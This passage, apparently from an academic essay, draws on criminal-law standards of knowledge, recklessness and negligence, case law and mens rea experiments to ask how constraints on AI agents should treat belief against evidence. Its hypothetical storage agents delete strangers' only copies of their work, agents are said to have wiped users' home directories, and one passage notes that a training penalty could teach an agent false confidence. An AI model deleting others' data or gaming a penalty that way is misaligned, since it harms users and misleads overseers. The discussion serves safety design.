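In *DPP v Morgan* (1975), a man in the Royal Air Force invited three colleagues home to have sex with his wife. The colleagues claimed he had told them that any resistance would be a pretence, and that they had believed she was consenting. A majority of the House of Lords held that a man who honestly believes a woman consents lacks the mental element of rape, however unreasonable his belief. The Lords still upheld the convictions because they were sure that no properly directed jury would have accepted the men's story.

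Parliament replaced this rule in the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which became law on 20 November 2003, five weeks after the decision in *R v G*. A man now commits rape if the other person does not consent and he does not *reasonably* believe that they do. In deciding whether his belief was reasonable, the jury considers all the circumstances, including any steps he took to find out.

A man who is sure of consent on terrible evidence has a low *c* and a high *r*. He would be acquitted under *Morgan* but not under the 2003 Act. The law on the age of consent changed in the same way. In 2000 the House of Lords required prosecutors in a child indecency case to prove that the defendant did not genuinely believe the child was 14 or over. For several offences against children aged 13 to 15, the 2003 Act excuses a mistake about age only if the defendant reasonably believed the child was at least 16.

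### Why consent and not fire?

The gravity of the harm may explain which test courts apply. Rape is much worse than damage to a shop, and perhaps people should take more care when they could do something worse. *Farnon* fits this pattern, since the death came under the stricter test and the damage to the building under the awareness test. But the awareness test also applied to the arson charge about endangering life, and murder requires intention. Graver harm strengthens the victim's claim to the defendant's care, but it usually also brings a heavier sentence, which strengthens the defendant's claim not to be punished for an honest mistake.

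Ease of checking explains more. A person about to have sex knows that consent matters and can ask the other person. The boys behind the shop could also have easily stamped out the burning newspapers, but they would first have had to think of the fire spreading. It seems fairer to require a reasonable answer from someone who already faces the question than from someone who never thinks of it.

In *Beckford v The Queen* (1987), an appeal from Jamaica, the Privy Council extended the reasoning of *Morgan* to self-defence. If a genuine but unreasonable belief in consent was a defence to rape, it thought, a genuine belief that one is under attack should be a defence to a crime of violence. Parliament later rejected the premise by requiring a belief in consent to be reasonable, but in 2008 it wrote the conclusion into statute, so an honest belief in an attack is still enough in English law. Mistaken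 self-defence can kill, so the gravity of the harm can't explain this difference, but ease of checking can, because a person who thinks he is under attack may have only a second to decide.

It doesn't explain everything, though. Cunningham had a stop tap within reach, and the court still required him to have foreseen the harm.

The defendant's limited capacity is a strong explanation for why the Lords overruled *Caldwell*, but it doesn't explain much else. If the Lords had been concerned only with capacity, they could have protected children without also clearing capable adults who had not noticed the risk. The law on consent also makes little allowance for incapacity. In *R v B* (2013), the Court of Appeal held that a man's delusional belief in consent could not count as reasonable. The two areas of law may differ partly because judges restored the awareness test for criminal damage, while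 elected politicians, who had more reason to listen to rape victims, imposed the reasonableness test for consent.

If ease of checking is the best of these explanations, a constraint could use different tests for different facts. An agent about to delete a folder with a stranger's name on it already has reason to ask who owns it, and can often find out by sending a message. Its position is closer to that of the men in *Morgan* than to that of the boys in *R v G*.

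### Threats, prescriptions and pharmacy prices

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Elonis v. United States* (2015) concerned a man who posted violent messages on Facebook, many of them as rap lyrics. The statute he was convicted under doesn't specify a mental state, and the jury instructions required only that a reasonable person would regard the posts as threats. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a reasonable-person standard is familiar in civil cases but conflicts with the usual requirement for a crime, "awareness of some wrongdoing" (reproduced in Indiana Courts' *Elonis v. US*, 2015).

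The Court reversed the conviction. It held that the mental-state requirement would be met if Elonis meant to make a threat or knew that people would take his posts as one. The government argued that recklessness should also be enough, but the Court declined to decide that question, according to Midpage's *Elonis v. United States*.

*Ruan v. United States* (2022) concerned two doctors convicted of unlawfully prescribing opioids and other controlled drugs. Federal law forbids dispensing these drugs "except as authorized", and doctors have authority to prescribe them for legitimate medical purposes. The government proposed asking whether a doctor had made an objectively reasonable effort to stay within that authority. The Court rejected this test because guilt would depend on the mind of a hypothetical doctor rather than the defendant's. Once a defendant produces evidence of authorisation, prosecutors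 must prove that he knew he was acting without authorisation or intended to do so.

The Court relied partly on the kind of conduct involved. Prescribing is usually useful, so a lack of authority is often what separates a crime from good medicine, and the penalties are severe. The Court added that the more unreasonable a doctor's claimed belief is, the more likely a jury is to conclude that he never held it, so a high *r* is again evidence of a high *c*.

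The Supreme Court adopted a recklessness standard in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman sent a singer hundreds of Facebook messages, some of which frightened her badly, and a Colorado jury convicted him under a reasonable-person test. The Court held that the First Amendment requires proof that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that she would take the messages as threats of violence.

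Justice Elena Kagan's argument was mainly about the effect on other speakers, not what Counterman deserved. She reasoned that if people can go to prison for misjudging how others will take their words, cautious speakers will avoid saying lawful things. Requiring purpose or knowledge would have protected speech even more, but she thought it would protect victims of threats too little. Justices Amy Coney Barrett and Clarence Thomas dissented and would have kept the reasonable-person test. Kagan's argument is especially relevant to AI constraints because it concerns how a rule affects people who have done nothing wrong. An AI agent that must avoid whatever a reasonable observer might object to could refuse many harmless tasks.

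In these three cases, a test of actual awareness made conviction harder. In *SuperValu* (2023), a civil case about fraud on the government, it made liability easier to establish. Pharmacies had to report their "usual and customary" prices to government health programmes. They allegedly reported their full retail prices while charging many customers less for the drugs, and allegedly believed these reports were inaccurate. The lower court ruled for the pharmacies because somebody could reasonably have read "usual and customary" in a way that made the reports correct.

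The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this defence, holding that what mattered was the pharmacies' own beliefs when they submitted their claims, not what a reasonable person might have believed. The pharmacies' alleged position resembles that of the underconfident storage agent, whose *c* is higher than its *r*. An actual-awareness test holds such a defendant liable, while a test based only on the reasonable person might not. The lower court's test was even more lenient than a threshold on *r*, because one reasonable reading of the phrase was enough to avoid liability, even if another reading was more probable.

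*Diaz v. United States* (2024) made knowledge easier to prove without changing the requirement itself. A woman drove into California with 54 pounds of methamphetamine hidden in her car and said she knew nothing about it. By six votes to three, the Court allowed an expert to testify that most couriers know they are carrying drugs, as long as he gave no opinion on whether she did. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, thought this was effectively an opinion about her mind. The legal test still depends on her own *c*, but jurors may now infer it from what is in effect a base rate for people in her position.

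### The two-stage rule for mistaken self-defence

Each court or legislature so far has chosen one test for each element of a crime, but the Code uses both for mistaken self-defence. Suppose a householder hears someone at his back door at night, thinks an intruder is about to kill him, and shoots dead a neighbour who was returning a key.

1. Under section 3.04, the householder may use deadly force if he *believes* it is immediately necessary to protect himself against death or another very serious harm, such as kidnapping. His actual belief is enough at this stage. If it is honest, he is not guilty of killing purposely, even if it is mistaken and unreasonable.
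2. Under section 3.09(2), he loses this justification for some lesser crimes if he was reckless or negligent in holding the belief. A reckless mistake leaves him open to conviction for a crime of recklessness, and a negligent one for a crime of negligence.

The table below applies the two stages to four householders. Both *c* and *r* are probabilities that the man at the door is harmless, in which case shooting him would break the constraint against killing innocent people. The numbers are illustrative.

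| Householder | *c* | *r* | Result under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has strong evidence of an attack and reads it correctly | 0.05 | 0.05 | No crime |
| Is sure of an attack on poor evidence | 0.02 | 0.60 | Negligent homicide |
| Believes there is an attack, but realises he may well be wrong | 0.30 | 0.60 | Manslaughter, the Code's crime of reckless killing |
| Has strong evidence of an attack but doesn't believe it, and shoots from spite | 0.95 | 0.05 | Murder |

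The first householder goes free only if a 5% risk of killing an innocent person is acceptable when his own life seems to be at stake. The third householder's case is slightly awkward because he has to believe that force is necessary while being aware of a substantial risk that it isn't. This makes sense if belief doesn't require near certainty.

Whether the killing can be murder depends on the householder's actual credence. The second householder therefore can't be convicted of murder, but the fourth can, because he didn't believe the good evidence he had. The second stage tests rational credence, which distinguishes the first householder from the second, although both are confident that they are under attack. The American Law Institute defines a "reasonable belief" as one that a person is not reckless or negligent in holding, so this stage is a requirement of reasonable belief that applies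 only to the lesser crimes.

Other legal systems make an all-or-nothing choice between honest and reasonable belief. In England, the second householder's honest belief can be a complete defence. New York requires the belief to be reasonable, as its highest court confirmed in *People v. Goetz* (1986), so he would lose the defence even against a murder charge. The Code's compromise avoids both extremes only where a lesser crime exists. If the only available offence requires purpose, someone who makes an unreasonable mistake goes free.

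Section 3.09(2) also covers a person who is reckless or negligent in "failing to acquire" relevant knowledge, so it can apply to people who avoid evidence. If the householder could safely have switched on the porch light and seen his neighbour, a court applying the Code can judge him by what he would have learned.

A similar rule applies to people who break the law to prevent something worse. Suppose an agent is sure that a folder holds the only copy of a stranger's work, but deletes it because it believes a full disk is about to crash the server and destroy hundreds of people's work. If the agent were a person and its belief were true, section 3.02 could justify the deletion. Now suppose the disk had been 99% full for a month without trouble, and a careful reading of the logs would have shown this. Under section 3.02(2), the agent's honest belief would still protect it from a charge of purposely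 destroying the work, but not from a charge that requires only negligence. It would also lose protection against the negligence charge if it had carelessly caused the emergency, perhaps by filling the disk with its own temporary files.

A court can reach two verdicts on one deletion because it is judging two offences. A constraint has to produce a single answer before the agent acts, and in this example only the part of the rule that depends on *r* would forbid deleting the folder.

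## Whether people can tell the grades apart

A jury can separate murder from manslaughter only if its members can tell a killer who knew someone would die from one who was only aware of a risk. A constraint on AI systems that borrows these grades has the same requirement, because somebody has to decide which grade each act falls under. Lawyers and psychologists have tested how well ordinary people do this, and found that they have the most trouble distinguishing knowledge from recklessness.

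### Sorting what John was thinking

Shen, Hoffman and colleagues ran the first large set of experiments on the Code's four grades, with 1,326 American adults recruited online (*Sorting Guilty Minds*, 2011). They wrote 30 very short stories about a man called John who causes some harm. Each story had five versions that differed only in the middle sentence, which revealed John's state of mind. In one story, John throws a small rock over his garden fence. In the reckless version, he is aware of a substantial risk that it will hit his neighbour's window but chooses to ignore it. Each participant read only one version of each story, so nobody could compare versions.

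In one experiment, 201 people read stories about a character named John and chose which of the four grades, or blamelessness, fitted him, using definitions they had in front of them. They were right about 78% of the purposeful stories and 88% of the blameless ones, but only 50% of the knowing, 48% of the negligent and 40% of the reckless ones. All of these scores are above the 20% expected from guessing. The stories seem to have been clear enough to sort, since nine criminal law professors did so with 84% accuracy.

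Other groups rated how severely John should be punished, from 0 to 9. They rated purposeful harm highest and blameless harm lowest, with negligent harm just above blameless, which matches the Code's order. But among people who had seen no definitions, the ratings for knowing and reckless harm differed significantly in only six of the 30 plots, and in one of those six, reckless harm got the higher rating. Showing people the definitions did not fix this.

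People may not see the difference between knowing and reckless harm, or they may see it and not think it matters. To find out, Shen and colleagues had 150 people sort some stories before rating others. Even those who sorted at least 75% of them correctly did not punish knowing harm significantly more than reckless harm, which suggests that confusion isn't the whole explanation.

An earlier study by Paul Robinson and John Darley found that people do punish knowing harm more. But unlike jurors, who see only one defendant, their participants saw all the versions of a story together, which made the difference obvious.

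Knowledge and recklessness may be the hardest grades to separate because they differ mainly in how likely the person thinks the harm is, and the line between them is an unspecified point on that scale. In some stories, the researchers signaled recklessness by writing that John "realizes it is very likely" that the harm will occur. A reader who called that knowledge would have been marked wrong, but may just have set *k* lower than the researchers did.

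### Do better instructions help?

For *The Language of Mens Rea* (2014), Ginther, Shen and colleagues tried to improve the wording and recruited more than 1,600 new participants. The original definition of recklessness said that a person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustified risk", which could suggest that only reckless people choose to go ahead despite a risk, when people who act knowingly do so too. The new definition said only that the person is aware of a substantial risk. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed phrases like "but chooses to ignore it" from the reckless stories and toned down wording that made the harm sound too probable.

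Rewording significantly improved people's ability to recognise recklessness, but recklessness and knowledge remained by far the hardest grades to identify. *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain* (Jones, Montague and Yaffe, 2020) reports a best result of 59% for reckless stories. In about 70% of the mistakes, people classed the reckless character as knowing, so they made that error in roughly 29% of all answers about those stories. People still did not punish the two grades differently.

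Some of the improvement may have come from easier stories, since lowering the probability in a reckless story moves it further from knowledge. The new definition also leaves out whether the risk was justified. This didn't matter in the experiments, because John never had a good enough reason for what he did. But for the storage agents, the definition would treat a routine clear-out and an emergency alike.

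### Facts instead of results

These stories were all about results, such as a broken window. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2018) studied circumstances, which matter more for the storage agents. It reports six experiments with 628 people in total, covering nine offences, including buying stolen goods and selling alcohol to a minor.

At first, participants had to infer from the evidence what John knew. In the drug-smuggling story, John is driving back to the United States from Mexico, where his uncle spends time with drug dealers. In the knowing version, he looks inside a bag of drugs and puts it in his car. In the reckless version, his uncle pays him $100 to take a bag across the border and says, with a wink, that it's just coffee. In the negligent version, his uncle hands him a gift-wrapped package and says it's a birthday present. A later experiment added a sentence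 stating what John was thinking.

The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the grade the researchers intended. Respondents chose from five options in the 2011 study and four in the 2018 study, which left out purpose.

| Grade | Results, state of mind given (2011) | Circumstances, evidence only (2018) | Circumstances, state of mind given (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 78% | Not tested | Not tested |
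| Knowledge | 50% | 81% | 76% if John's conduct also showed it, otherwise 67% |
| Recklessness | 40% | 40% | 58% |
| Negligence | 48% | 53% | 63% |
| Blameless | 88% | 74% | 78% |

Ginther and colleagues conclude that people largely grasp the Code's hierarchy for circumstances. That seems fair for clear cases, such as a man who has looked in the bag. The reckless stories were deliberately written to leave room for doubt, and people split between knowledge (28%), recklessness (40%) and negligence (30%). More worryingly, about four in ten still chose a grade other than recklessness after reading that John thought there was a good chance, or that it was quite possible, that the bag contained drugs.

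### Convicting people who didn't know

In the next experiments, participants gave verdicts. When the statute specified no mental state, fewer than half convicted John if he was negligent, but 82% did if he was reckless. The rate rose only to 88% if he acted knowingly, or 91% if his conduct made his knowledge plain. So the distinction that matters most to people is whether the defendant was aware of the risk, which fits the Code's choice of recklessness as its default.

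The researchers then gave 103 people a statute that required John to act "knowingly", with the word in bold and a definition underneath. The statute made almost no difference, and 81% still convicted the reckless John.

In the last experiment, 94 people gave a verdict under the same kind of statute and then classified John's state of mind. About 33% said the reckless John knew, compared with 18% of people who classified him without being told that a conviction depended on his state of mind. Ginther and colleagues suspect that people unconsciously infer knowledge when they need it to reach a verdict they already think is right.

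This can only be part of the explanation. If about 81% of these participants also convicted him, then at least 48% convicted a man they themselves classified as not knowing. They must have missed the requirement, misunderstood it or overridden it. Real jurors might be stricter because, unlike these participants, they deliberate together and must be sure beyond reasonable doubt.

Suppose a developer adopts the rule "never knowingly destroy other people's property" and has people review what its agents delete. The well-calibrated storage agent, with a *c* of 0.40, does not break this rule if *k* is 0.95. Many reviewers would probably say it did, because they would in effect be applying a rule against recklessness. The developer might prefer that rule, but an agent trained on these reviews would learn a different constraint from the written one.

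### Does "knew" have a fixed meaning?

James Macleod's *Belief States in Criminal Law* (2016) raises the possibility that jurors follow their instructions and use the word "know" as people ordinarily do. He cites experiments by philosophers and psychologists to argue that people's judgments about what somebody knew vary with the context and with how they morally evaluate that person's conduct. If he is right, knowledge and recklessness are closer together in practice than lawyers assume, even when jurors do what the judge tells them.

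An experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe illustrates how moral evaluation can affect a related judgment, whether someone acted intentionally. In both versions of the story, a chief executive makes a decision purely for business reasons, knowing how it will affect the environment. When the decision harmed the environment, 82% of people said he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, fewer than one in four said he had helped intentionally.

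Ginther and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Pam Mueller, Lawrence Solan and John Darley that used a story in which a worker suffers an electric shock during an emergency repair. Even when the employer thought there was only a 3% chance of a shock, 35% of participants said the employer had acted intentionally. Under the Code, the employer would have had neither purpose nor knowledge.

Both experiments are about intention, so they support Macleod's claim about knowledge only indirectly. But if the claim is right, a better definition may not help much, because people may stretch the Code's word "aware" just as they stretch "know". A numerical threshold would leave less room for this, which is another reason for the clearer standard Simons recommends. It wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because someone who disapproves of an act may also overestimate how sure the actor was.

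Mental states can be real even when people have trouble labeling them. Two people can disagree about whether a bath is warm or hot, though it has a definite temperature. Likewise, an agent can have a credence of 0.40 even if reviewers can't agree on what to call it.

### One briefcase or several

Jones and colleagues looked for a difference between the mental states themselves. Some legal sceptics think "knowing" and "reckless" are just labels that judges and juries attach to people they want to punish more or less, and describe nothing in the defendant's mind. The researchers reasoned that if the two states differ, brain activity should differ too.

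The researchers scanned the brains of 40 people as each made 125 decisions about whether to carry a briefcase across an imaginary border. Before each decision, participants saw a picture of one to five briefcases, exactly one of which held valuable contents, and a picture of ten tunnels, some with guards who would search anyone passing through. They would get one briefcase and one tunnel at random.

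With only one briefcase on the screen, the participant knew that it held the valuable contents. With two to five, the probability that a case held them ranged from 50% down to 20%, and the researchers treated a decision to carry as reckless. Getting the contents past the guards earned $2,000 in play money, and getting caught with them cost $4,000. Carrying an empty case cost $500, and declining to carry one cost $1,500. Participants took home 1% of the total from one randomly chosen round.

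The researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort patterns into categories, on the brain scans of all but one participant and tested it on the person left out. They repeated this for each participant. The classifier correctly distinguished knowing from reckless states 71% of the time for people who saw the tunnels before the briefcases, but only 32.1% of the time for people who saw the briefcases first.

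Jones and colleagues conclude that the distinction is more than a projection by judges and juries. The 71% result gives this some support, but the failure in the other half of the experiment makes that support much weaker. They suggest that a difference may exist in that half too, but that the scanner can't detect it. The classifier may also have picked up on the pictures themselves, since a picture of one briefcase looks different from a picture of four. One of the regions that helped identify reckless states was the occipital cortex, which processes vision.

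They also write that ordinary people do only slightly better than a coin toss and that the classifier outperformed them. This comparison is unfair to people because participants in the 2011 study got about half of the knowing stories right when choosing among five options, whereas the classifier had only two.

The most serious limitation for a constraint is the choice of probabilities. The experiment compared a credence of 1 with credences between 0.20 and 0.50, and tested none between 0.50 and 1. It may show that certainty differs from substantial doubt, but it can't show whether anything changes in the brain at 0.80 or 0.95, where a rule about knowledge has to set its threshold. The classifier also couldn't have found the categories by itself, because the researchers had to label the rounds for it. They stress that the method detects a state only during the scan, so it can't establish what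 a defendant was thinking months earlier.

### Robots that "know"

In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer tested whether people also apply these labels to machines. Their 513 participants read about an agent that knowingly runs a risk of causing substantial harm. The agent was a human for some participants, a group such as a company for others, and a robot run by AI for the rest. Participants attributed recklessness to all three to a similar degree and rated the act similarly wrong.

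Stuart and Kneer checked whether people were only speaking loosely, as when someone says that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold. They let participants say that the robot "knew" about the risk only in a metaphorical sense, but participants were mostly unwilling to use this weaker description.

In a related experiment from the same year, the two researchers described an AI system that risks poisoning people with a new fertiliser. Participants were more willing to call the system reckless when the story gave it more sophisticated abilities, and they then tended to shift blame from its human user to the system. The way a developer describes its product could therefore affect who gets blamed.

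Both experiments date from before chatbots became part of daily life, and people who now use AI systems every week may judge such systems differently. Even in 2021, though, reviewers would probably have found it natural to call a storage agent reckless. That is no evidence that a real agent has a credence about whose folder it is deleting. In the experiments, the researchers wrote the robot's awareness of the risk into the story.

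## Whether a test for blame can settle what an agent may do

Criminal courts examine a defendant's mental state after the harm to decide how much blame and punishment the defendant deserves, whereas a constraint has to specify what an agent may do before it acts. Someone could therefore accept the Code's four grades of mental state and still think they have no bearing on constraints.

The conventional view in moral philosophy is that the facts determine whether someone acted permissibly, while their beliefs bear only on whether they are culpable. In an example from Whiting's *Guided by the Truth*, a friend asks Sally for a peanut and assures her that he has no allergies, but he is severely allergic. On this view, Sally acts impermissibly if she gives him the peanut, though nobody should blame her. If the view is right, neither *c* nor *r* affects whether an act is permissible, and the four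 grades matter only when we decide whom to excuse.

A third possibility is to separate, as Lazar does, objective permissibility, which depends on all the facts, from subjective permissibility, which depends on the agent's imperfect information. Firefighters sometimes burn off dry undergrowth to prevent bigger fires. If a hot wind will blow towards the town this afternoon, starting a burn this morning is objectively wrong, but it may be subjectively permissible if the firefighters have no reason to expect the wind. Subjective permissibility is also different from blamelessness, because a firefighter who started a sensible burn purely for the pleasure of watching it could be blamed even though the burn was permissible.

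Whiting doesn't think we can avoid choosing between the facts and a person's information by saying that "ought" has several senses, because someone deciding what to do asks only one question, "What ought I to do?", and the answer has to depend on one or the other. Anyone who writes a constraint for an automated agent has to answer the same question about what the agent ought to do.

### Sam, Agatha and the blind curve

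Larry Alexander attacked the conventional view in 2023. In his main example, Sam is driving to a meeting, within the speed limit and in the proper right-hand lane, when he comes to a blind curve. Around the curve, Agatha is lying unconscious in his lane after a seizure. Sam thinks he is very unlikely to hurt anyone, but he kills her. Paul, standing at the apex of the curve, can see them both. He can also see that there is no oncoming traffic, so Sam would have harmed nobody by swinging into the left-hand lane.

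If we judge by the facts, Sam should have taken a blind curve on the wrong side of the road. Alexander thinks this verdict is useless. Sam couldn't have followed it, since he had no idea Agatha was there. Future drivers in his position have nothing to learn from it, since we want them to stay on the right.

Alexander also uses a three-pill version of Jackson's drug case. The agent knows that the safe but imperfect pill is not the right choice on the facts, but would be culpable for gambling on either of the others. It is odd for a theory of permissibility to imply that people can deserve blame for refusing to do what they know is impermissible.

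Alexander himself holds that people may do anything that is not reckless given their own estimate of the risk and the reasons they are aware of. On this view, Sam did not violate Agatha's rights. Alexander admits that it looks paradoxical for one person's rights to depend on what another person believes.

He takes this test from criminal law but insists that it is not a test of blame. Someone who takes an unjustifiable risk under a terrible threat is reckless, but may not be culpable if a person of reasonable firmness would also have given in. This is a good answer to the objection that criminal standards only measure blame. The Code defines recklessness separately from defences such as duress and insanity, so a constraint can use the definition without the defences. It can also omit the requirement of a gross deviation, as in the storage examples.

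Alexander's examples are less helpful for choosing between beliefs and evidence. Sam's evidence supports his confidence that the lane is clear, so his *c* and *r* are both low. Johnson's overtaking driver, by contrast, thought she was very unlikely to meet a car, but the chance was about 49% given what she knew.

| Driver on a blind curve | *c* | *r* | By the facts | By the evidence | By the driver's beliefs |
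|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam stays in the right-hand lane and kills Agatha | Low | Low | Impermissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Sam swings into the empty left-hand lane | High | High | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Johnson's driver overtakes and hits a car | Low | About 0.49 | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible |

Sam's two options count against the fact-relative reading, but an evidence-based rule and a belief-based rule give the same verdicts on them. The two rules give different verdicts only in the case of Johnson's driver, and few people would say that she was allowed to overtake.

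### Bombs, apologies and excuses

Defenders of the fact-relative view can point to cases where a third party may intervene. Suppose Al is about to turn on a light and has no reason to think the switch is dangerous. Alice believes the switch will set off a bomb and kill several people, and she can prevent this by tasering him. If there is a bomb, a fact-relativist can say that Alice may stop Al because what he is about to do is impermissible. Alexander replies that Alice, too, can act only on her beliefs. If the bomb is a convincing fake, she tasers a harmless man but is not reckless.

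Alexander seems right about this, and his answer is useful for automated agents. A developer might run a second program that monitors the storage agent and blocks dangerous deletions. The monitor can act on its own evidence that somebody may lose their work, without establishing that the agent is doing anything impermissible.

Another reply is that people who cause harm innocently often owe something afterwards. Somebody who takes a bicycle that she reasonably thinks is abandoned has to give it back when the owner appears. Alexander accepts that the facts settle such duties, but they arise later, when people know the facts, so they couldn't have guided the original decision. He thinks some apologies only express regret, as when a subway car lurches and one passenger bumps into another. Lazar's view allows a simpler answer, that a permissible act can still wrong somebody and call for an apology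 or reparation. An operator might then owe a stranger compensation for a lost folder even if the evidence had made deleting it permissible.

Alexander also appeals to tort law, under which a driver who takes no undue risks usually doesn't have to pay for the damage she causes. This counts against the fact-relative reading. But in an ordinary negligence case, courts consider whether the driver took reasonable care, not whether she thought she did, so tort law supports *r* better than *c*.

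Finally, a fact-relativist can say that Sam acted impermissibly but has a complete excuse. Alexander thinks this would make far too many acts impermissible. Suppose you always drive to work on Elm Street, which is two minutes faster than Maple Street. One morning a child drowns in a pond beside Maple Street, where you could easily have saved him. If people have a duty to perform easy rescues, then on this view you acted impermissibly by taking your usual route.

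Self-defence raises a similar problem, because defensive force is permissible only if it is necessary. In most cases a gentler method would have worked, such as saying the one word that terrifies the attacker, but the defender didn't know it. If necessity depends on the facts rather than on what the defender knew, most self-defence would be impermissible and merely excusable. Alexander adds that we often can't find out whether an attacker would have gone through with the attack. This point is weaker, because there can be a truth about what the attacker would have done even if nobody can discover it, though an agent can't base a decision on that truth.

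### Beliefs formed carelessly

A reviewer of Alexander's paper objected that people can form beliefs lazily or to suit themselves, and that his account leaves out negligence. Alexander answers that ruling out negligent acts as well as reckless ones would not make permissibility depend on the facts, because people who are neither reckless nor negligent can still cause harm. That is true, but the reviewer's objection supports making permissibility depend on the evidence rather than on the facts.

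His other answer is that people can act only on the beliefs they have at the time, even if they were careless earlier, as Joe may have been when he skipped the screening clinic.

This answer depends heavily on a duty to become informed. The philosopher Holly Smith has argued that belief-relative theories of constraints can't properly explain when people have such a duty. Swenson argues in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information* that they can. Even if he is right, a duty that depends on a person's beliefs will be weak when those beliefs are badly wrong.

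The overconfident storage agent illustrates the problem. Suppose again that deleting the folder has a benefit of 1, destroying somebody's only copy has a harm of 10, and a check would show whose folder it is.

- By the agent's own credence of 0.02, deleting without checking is worth 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.80. Checking first is worth 0.98, minus the cost of the check. The agent should therefore check only if this costs less than 0.18.
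- On its evidence, *r* is 0.40. Deleting without checking is worth 1 − 0.40 × 10 = −3, so without a check it should leave the folder alone, which is worth 0. Checking first is worth 0.60 minus the cost of the check, so it is worthwhile at any cost below 0.60.

If a check has a burden of 0.30, the agent has no duty to run it according to its own beliefs, although its evidence makes the check well worth running. The agent may therefore skip the check that could have corrected its careless belief.

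### Fairness and guidance

Criminal lawyers have at least two reasons for requiring awareness, and they don't apply equally well to a rule about what to do.

One reason to judge recklessness by what the defendant actually foresaw is fairness to people who could not have known better. Lord Bingham thought it unjust to convict a child because somebody else would have realised the danger. This is a strong objection to a criminal conviction, which brings stigma and often a sentence, but a much weaker one to a rule against lighting the fire, because the rule itself doesn't punish anyone. If a child who could not see the danger breaks the rule, we can say he did something impermissible without blaming him.

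The other reason is that nobody can act on a risk they don't see. This reason concerns guidance, so it applies to constraints at least as much as to criminal law. If a constraint forbids deleting a folder when *r* is at least 0.10, the overconfident agent, which believes its evidence supports 0.02, will think it may delete the folder. Alexander's complaint about Sam and the facts therefore seems to apply to evidence too.

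Way and Whiting (2016), in *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance*, examine a careful version of this argument, which philosophers use against the fact-relative view:

1. If you ought to do something, you are able to do it for the reasons that make it the thing you ought to do.
2. If you are able to do it for those reasons, they are within your perspective, which for simplicity means that you know them.
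3. So if you ought to do something, you know the reasons that make it the thing you ought to do.

They think the argument relies on an ambiguity in "able". Serena, a tennis player, is on a plane with her racket in the hold. She has the general ability to serve, because she has the skill, but not the specific ability to serve here and now. Similarly, people have the general ability to take an umbrella because it is raining, even when they don't know it is raining. Step 2 is therefore plausible only for specific ability, so step 1 has to be about specific ability too, which makes it a very strong claim.

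The philosopher Errol Lord defends the strong claim by arguing that you can't be required to do something unless you could deserve credit for doing it. Way and Whiting answer with the case of a doctor who must choose between drug A, which would cure her patient, and drug B, which would only relieve the pain. She is unable to give drug A, but she doesn't know this, and her evidence suggests that she can. Since nobody can be required to do the impossible, she ought to give drug B. But she would deserve no credit for giving it, because she would be passing over what looks to her like a cure.

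Way and Whiting don't endorse the fact-relative view. They argue only that this objection to it fails. The evidence-based rule is easier to defend because it can satisfy even the argument's conclusion. The overconfident agent already knows the reasons against deleting the folder, since it has seen the stranger's name on the files and the logs that show no backup, but it draws the wrong conclusion from them. A rule about *r* fails to guide an agent only if the agent couldn't have drawn the right conclusion no matter how carefully it thought. This condition is close to Hart's question about a negligent person's capacities.

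*Holly M. Smith, Making Morality Work*, a review of Smith's 2018 book, distinguishes two jobs for a moral theory, saying what is right and guiding people's choices. Smith thinks both error and uncertainty can stop a theory from guiding anyone. The pills case involves uncertainty, which a rule about credences handles well. The case of the overconfident agent involves error, and a rule about *c* handles it no better than a rule about *r*. Whether developers tell the agent to consider its own credence, its evidence or simply whose work it is, it will read the logs, decide that the files are temporary and delete them.

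People normally follow any of these rules by looking at the world, not by inspecting their own confidence. In another of Whiting's examples, Marcie sees from Sherman's symptoms that he needs life-saving medicine, and gives it to him. She relies on the symptoms to do the right thing, though they are not what makes it right.

The two credence rules do differ for an agent that doubts its own judgment. Suppose it was 98% sure that each of a set of folders was safe to delete, then learns that 40% of them mattered. A rule about *r* gives it a reason to distrust its next estimate that a folder has a 0.02 chance of mattering, while a rule about *c* leaves it free to delete until its credence changes.

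### What a designer can change

Legislators can threaten to punish carelessness, which may lead people to check for risks more carefully, but they can't directly change how people interpret evidence. Developers can use training to change how an automated agent interprets evidence, and they can also require it to run certain checks. So when an agent fails to see a risk, developers can try to fix how it forms beliefs instead of weakening the constraint.

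*Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) suggests that AI systems may have a stronger obligation than humans to hold certain beliefs, because they have more memory and processing power and may come closer to ideal rationality. It draws on the nineteenth-century philosopher W. K. Clifford, who held that believing anything on insufficient evidence is always morally wrong. Lazar notes that artificial agents can process more information than people, at least within a narrow field, and don't panic. But the agents that wiped their users' home directories had enough processing power and still made that mistake. A better argument for a strict standard is that developers can improve an agent's judgment, rather than that its judgment is already good.

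Suppose developers want a fact to hold with probability at least *p* whenever an agent performs a certain action. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (2020) proves that, under some technical conditions, the system achieves this if and only if the agent's degree of belief in the fact, averaged over the occasions when it acts, is at least *p*. For the storage agent, this means that at most 10% of deletions will destroy somebody's only copy if and only if the agent's degree of belief in that harm, at the time of deletion, averages at most 0.10.

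The theorem is about the belief the agent *should* have, so the relevant credence is *r*. The overconfident agent's *c* averages only 0.02, but about 40% of its deletions destroy somebody's work.

A limit on the average is also weaker than a limit on each act. If an agent deletes nine folders with an *r* of 0.01 and one with an *r* of 0.40, its average is 0.049, which is below 0.10 even though one stranger faces a 40% risk. To protect that person, the limit has to apply to each deletion.

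Training gives developers another reason to use *r*. Suppose they penalise an agent whenever it deletes a folder with a *c* of 0.10 or more. The agent could learn to leave risky folders alone, but it could also learn to be more confident that they are safe. If the developers instead base the penalty on their own estimate of what the evidence supported, the agent gains nothing from false confidence. Their estimate may be wrong, though, and the agent would then learn their mistakes.

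Alexander could reply that this constrains only developers. They may be reckless to release an agent they know is overconfident, but the agent can still act only on the beliefs it has. Much of the responsibility does belong to the developers. However, they also need to specify how the agent should behave, and "delete a folder only if your evidence makes it safe" is a better specification than "delete a folder only if you feel sure".

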